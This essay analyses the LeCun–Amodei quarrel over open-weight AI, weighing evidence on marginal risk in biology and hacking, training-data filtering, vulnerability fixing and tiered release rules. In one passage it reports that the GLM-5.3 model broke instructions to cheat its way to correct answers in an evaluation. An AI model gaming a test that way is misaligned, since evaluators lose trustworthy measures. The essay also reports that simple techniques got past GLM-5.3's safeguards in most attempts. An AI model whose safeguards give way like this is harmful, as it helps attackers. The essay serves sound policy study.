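On 22 November 2026 LeCun criticized Amodei in response to a video of him telling Congress in 2023 that a company can monitor a model it controls and cut off users, but that a model released in an uncontrolled way is "entirely out of your hands". Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, quotes LeCun accusing Amodei of "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2 to get open models outlawed and keep control for himself. LeCun called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism" and likened it to the Ottoman Empire banning the printing press for Arabic.

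LeCun had already used the Ottoman comparison at Cannes and spoken of medieval obscurantism at the UN, where he was attacking limits on access in general. A printing press spreads what people already know, so the comparison suits a model that only answers questions from its training data, but it is a poor fit for an agent that can break into other companies' computers.

GPT-2 was a fair example. OpenAI withheld the full language model in February 2019, when Amodei was its vice president of research, because it feared a flood of convincing fake news. 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the quarrel, cites a later test in which Cornell University researchers rated the credibility of the model's output out of ten. A half-sized version that OpenAI had already released scored 6.72 and the full one 6.91, so withholding the full model had protected people from very little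 extra deception. The episode shows that OpenAI was too cautious once, with a model far weaker than today's, but it doesn't show that Amodei was insincere.

Faisal found no public reply from Amodei, but Amodei had addressed the accusation four months earlier, in his July statement. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote, and he called open-weights models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, as well as tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against companies that copy American models by training on their outputs.

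The statement came out while Anthropic was at odds with much of its industry. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others had signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight AI. In 2023 LeCun had accused Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of lobbying to capture the regulators. Signing a letter takes little effort, but it is hard to reconcile with a plan to have open models banned, so either OpenAI and Google had changed their minds or LeCun had misjudged them.

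Anthropic stands to gain if its open competitors struggle, and mandatory testing could amount to a ban on any open model that fails. Amodei left room for open models to pass, saying that new training methods might make open weights safer. LeCun told the Senate in 2023 that he would welcome working with regulators on standards for red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Both men have supported testing, but Amodei wants it to be compulsory and done before release, while a government can still keep the weights private.

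## Where they part, and what the evidence shows

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing the decision to publish a model's weights on marginal risk, which is how much an open release adds to the misuse that closed models and older tools such as web search already allow. Total risk is the wrong measure because some of it would exist anyway. Tegmark's claim that a capable model gives many people an ability they now lack implies that the marginal risk is large, while LeCun's remark that you can get the same recipes from Google implies that it is small.

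### Why the size of the increase matters

How much defenders must reduce the harm from each attack depends on how many more people a release enables to attempt one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people are able to attempt a certain attack and 1 in 10,000 of them tries each year. We would expect one attempt a century. If a release raises the number of able people to 10,000, we would expect one attempt a year, and defenders would have to cut the harm from each attempt by 99% to keep the total expected harm from rising. If the release raises the number only to 110, a cut of about 9% is enough. In general, when a release multiplies attempts by k, the break-even cut is 1 − 1/k. LeCun's "my good AI against your bad AI" argument is therefore easy to believe when k is 1.1 but very hard to believe when k is 100.

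The answer also depends on the starting point against which a release is compared. A developer whose model is slightly better than the last open one can truthfully say that its release adds little, and so can the next developer. If each release adds 10% to the number of attempts, ten in a row multiply it by 2.6, and 49 multiply it by more than 100. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn about this build-up in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which they wrote for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, together with the Chinese developer Z.ai.

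Kapoor and colleagues applied their test to seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. The test doesn't always favour openness. They judged that open image models had added considerable risk of sexualised pictures of real people made without consent, because amateurs could now make pictures that had once required skill with Photoshop, and there were already victims. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws.

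They left out AI takeover, Tegmark's main worry. Tse and colleagues also leave out loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Their position is close to LeCun's claim that existential risk is "disconnected" from open source. But no such disaster has happened, so there would be little evidence either way.

### Novices in the laboratory

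SecureBio's 2023 experiment with Llama 2 is among the six incomplete studies. Kapoor and colleagues accept that an open model can give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but they point out that the same information is on the internet, and they found no evidence of marginal risk in the study. They add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed. Llama 2 is long out of date, so the experiment now matters mostly because it left open whether open models add to the risk from information already online.

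OpenAI tried to answer that question before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. The trained model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. They concluded that gpt-oss might marginally raise what open models could do in biology. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), any increase was small because another open model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests.

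This is more reassuring about gpt-oss than about open models as a whole. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes one test of troubleshooting and practical know-how in biology. The larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models were within five points of the estimated score for a human expert. OpenAI's release added little partly because other companies had already released open models with similar abilities.

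A high score on a biology test doesn't mean that a beginner can use the model to make anything. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial of this so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. The participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

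Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Specialists and skilled forecasters had expected AI to raise the rate from 12% to 27%. Participants in both the AI and non-AI groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

AI helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. The break-even formula implies that defenders would need to cut the harm per attempt by 24% to offset the central estimate and by 57% to offset the top of the range. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling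 of the odds.

This is the best evidence yet for LeCun's point about "the hard lab work". But the models are now more than a year old, and the participants were novices. Anthropic was worried about people with basic technical training, who may be better at spotting a wrong answer. The internet-only result may also weaken Tegmark's case a little. If about one beginner in fifteen can complete the core tasks with a search engine, the skill may be less scarce than his side assumes. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine the steps into one project.

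The beginners in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) worked entirely at a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with a background in science or engineering did longer written and coding tasks. A study like this can measure whether a model helps a beginner reach an expert's answer, but Hong's trial is a good reason not to assume that the beginner could then do the experiment.

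### Leaving the skill out of the model

Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't recall the copies, and users can remove the model's safeguards. But the developer still decides what the model learns before release. Tse and colleagues call filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences. They cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted later malicious training much better than models patched afterwards, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But a user can still give the model the missing documents.

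Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tried this on a frontier model. The Next Web (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training. Its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, so the filtering took back about a sixth of the improvement. It doesn't seem to have crippled the model. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and a month later Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

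The small effect is not very surprising, because much of hacking is programming, which nobody wants to remove. Z.ai saw something similar as it scaled up the later stages of training. On the Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3*, the company writes that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". It calls the ability "emergent", which is slightly misleading, since Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also trained the model to find vulnerabilities. Dangerous biology may be easier to leave out, because a coding assistant doesn't need virology.

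Filtering is a partial exception to Tegmark's premise that safeguards do not constrain a person who holds the weights. Nobody can activate knowledge that the model never acquired. But outsiders may be able to teach it to the model, so 81% is best read as a minimum.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low. At the time, they knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used open models for this. They stated that their rating assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

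GLM-5.3 made those assumptions harder to defend. Z.ai announced the model in August 2026 and, according to Axios, reported that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the models Z.ai tested, only those two did better on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. Z.ai let selected security partners examine the model for two weeks before it published the weights.

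Z.ai defended the release much as LeCun might have. According to the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen, it argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, rather than controlled by a few closed-model companies. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. However, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in a 17 August post about open models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

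Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. They concluded that the release significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

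Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its comparison of safeguards matters less than it seems to, because people can remove even excellent safeguards from an open model. Its finding that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on its own is more important, and others broadly support it. Fasano and colleagues cite the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security company Irregular also saw it carry out multistage attacks. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model broke instructions in a separate evaluation, so its test scores call for some caution.

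Openness gives defenders the same tool as attackers, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck later examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, which means about 4% had been fixed.

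Those defenders had a powerful model before most attackers did, so a lack of AI for finding flaws can't have been what slowed them down. Giving more people such a model may add to the backlog of flaws waiting to be fixed, unless it also helps them write and check the fixes. Large companies can fix flaws faster. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed that many in October alone. A volunteer who maintains free software can't work at that pace, and Z.ai's argument was partly about helping such volunteers.

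So far there has been no collapse. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that recorded flaws had passed 100,000 by mid-November, while the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. This partly supports LeCun, but a steady share of a doubled total still means about twice as many exploited flaws. In June, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported that much of the AI-made malware in circulation was still poor, but that was before GLM-5.3 was released.

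### How far behind are open models?

LeCun's argument about concentrated power depends on open models being good enough that people want to use them. Open models are getting closer to the frontier. CFG cites a 2024 estimate that they trailed the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, puts the gap in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

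On AISI's 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February and cost less to run, at $6.12 per task against $15.17. CAISI also found the two models similar at hacking. AISI's longer test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

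AISI warned that the result did not predict whether open models would match the bigger jump Mythos Preview had made in April. By late September, about five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". KrASIA reported that GLM-5.3 ranked second, behind Fable 5, on an independent test of software engineering.

A short gap between open and closed models supports LeCun's argument about power, because people who refuse to depend on a closed company give up only a few months of progress. It is a problem for Tegmark because it limits how long a closed company can keep a dangerous skill scarce by withholding its weights. A few months' head start still helps if defenders can repair their software in that time, but judging by the Glasswing figures, many probably can't.

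The number of people who depend on open models is harder to estimate. CFG cites GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. The number of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America also rose sharply. CFG admits that few studies measure what open models themselves contribute to the economy. AISI depends on open models for some of its safety research.

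Open weights spread control over how people use today's models more widely than control over who builds the next ones. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever its developer decides later, which gives them real independence. But the largest models need substantial computing power and expertise, as Tse and colleagues point out, and this limits a small country as well as a would-be attacker. Kapoor and colleagues doubted that open models would do much to loosen the concentrated markets for chips and computing. LeCun feared that a few firms in China and on the American West Coast would control what people read. Users of GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi still depend on the Chinese companies that make these models to publish the next version.

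### Deciding by tested capability

The July 2026 industry letter against restricting open-weight AI supports LeCun's position. Some signatories also make money when people run open models, because Nvidia sells the chips and Microsoft rents out the computers. OpenAI signed the letter too, but a few weeks later Brockman warned about powerful open hacking models. A company can support open weights in general and still be alarmed by a particular release.

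The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts, overlaps with both men's positions. Tse and colleagues cite it as saying that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, which is close to LeCun's position. They also cite its warning that small risks add up over successive releases, which matters more if, as Tegmark stresses, nobody can take a release back. According to Zhang, the report also warns that measuring marginal risk requires a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

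Other proposals would sort models into tiers. CFG wants developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. Tse and colleagues use three zones. Developers would publish green models in full, release yellow ones in stages or only to approved users, and hold back red ones. Tse and colleagues would also set a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones, and would judge an open model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced person could make from it.

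These schemes combine Tegmark's view that some models are too dangerous to publish with LeCun's view that openness has large benefits and most models don't need heavy restrictions. A rule based on tested capability also avoids LeCun's complaint about "arbitrary limits on computation levels".

The tiers do not specify who has to prove what. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If he is right, requiring proof of safety could block nearly every powerful open model, while requiring proof of danger could let through a model whose dangers the testers missed. Tegmark's comparison with drug companies suggests that he would require proof of safety, and LeCun's impatience with "wild speculations" suggests that he would require proof of danger.

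Who decides on a release also matters. Z.ai helped write the three-zone framework, which presents the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access. In the last stage everyone could download the weights, so security partners got a head start of about two weeks. Governments have also had little time. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that Moonshot launched on 16 July and planned to release as open weights by 27 July. Eleven days may be enough to run the tests, but it leaves very little time to act on a bad result, especially when the developer is in another country.
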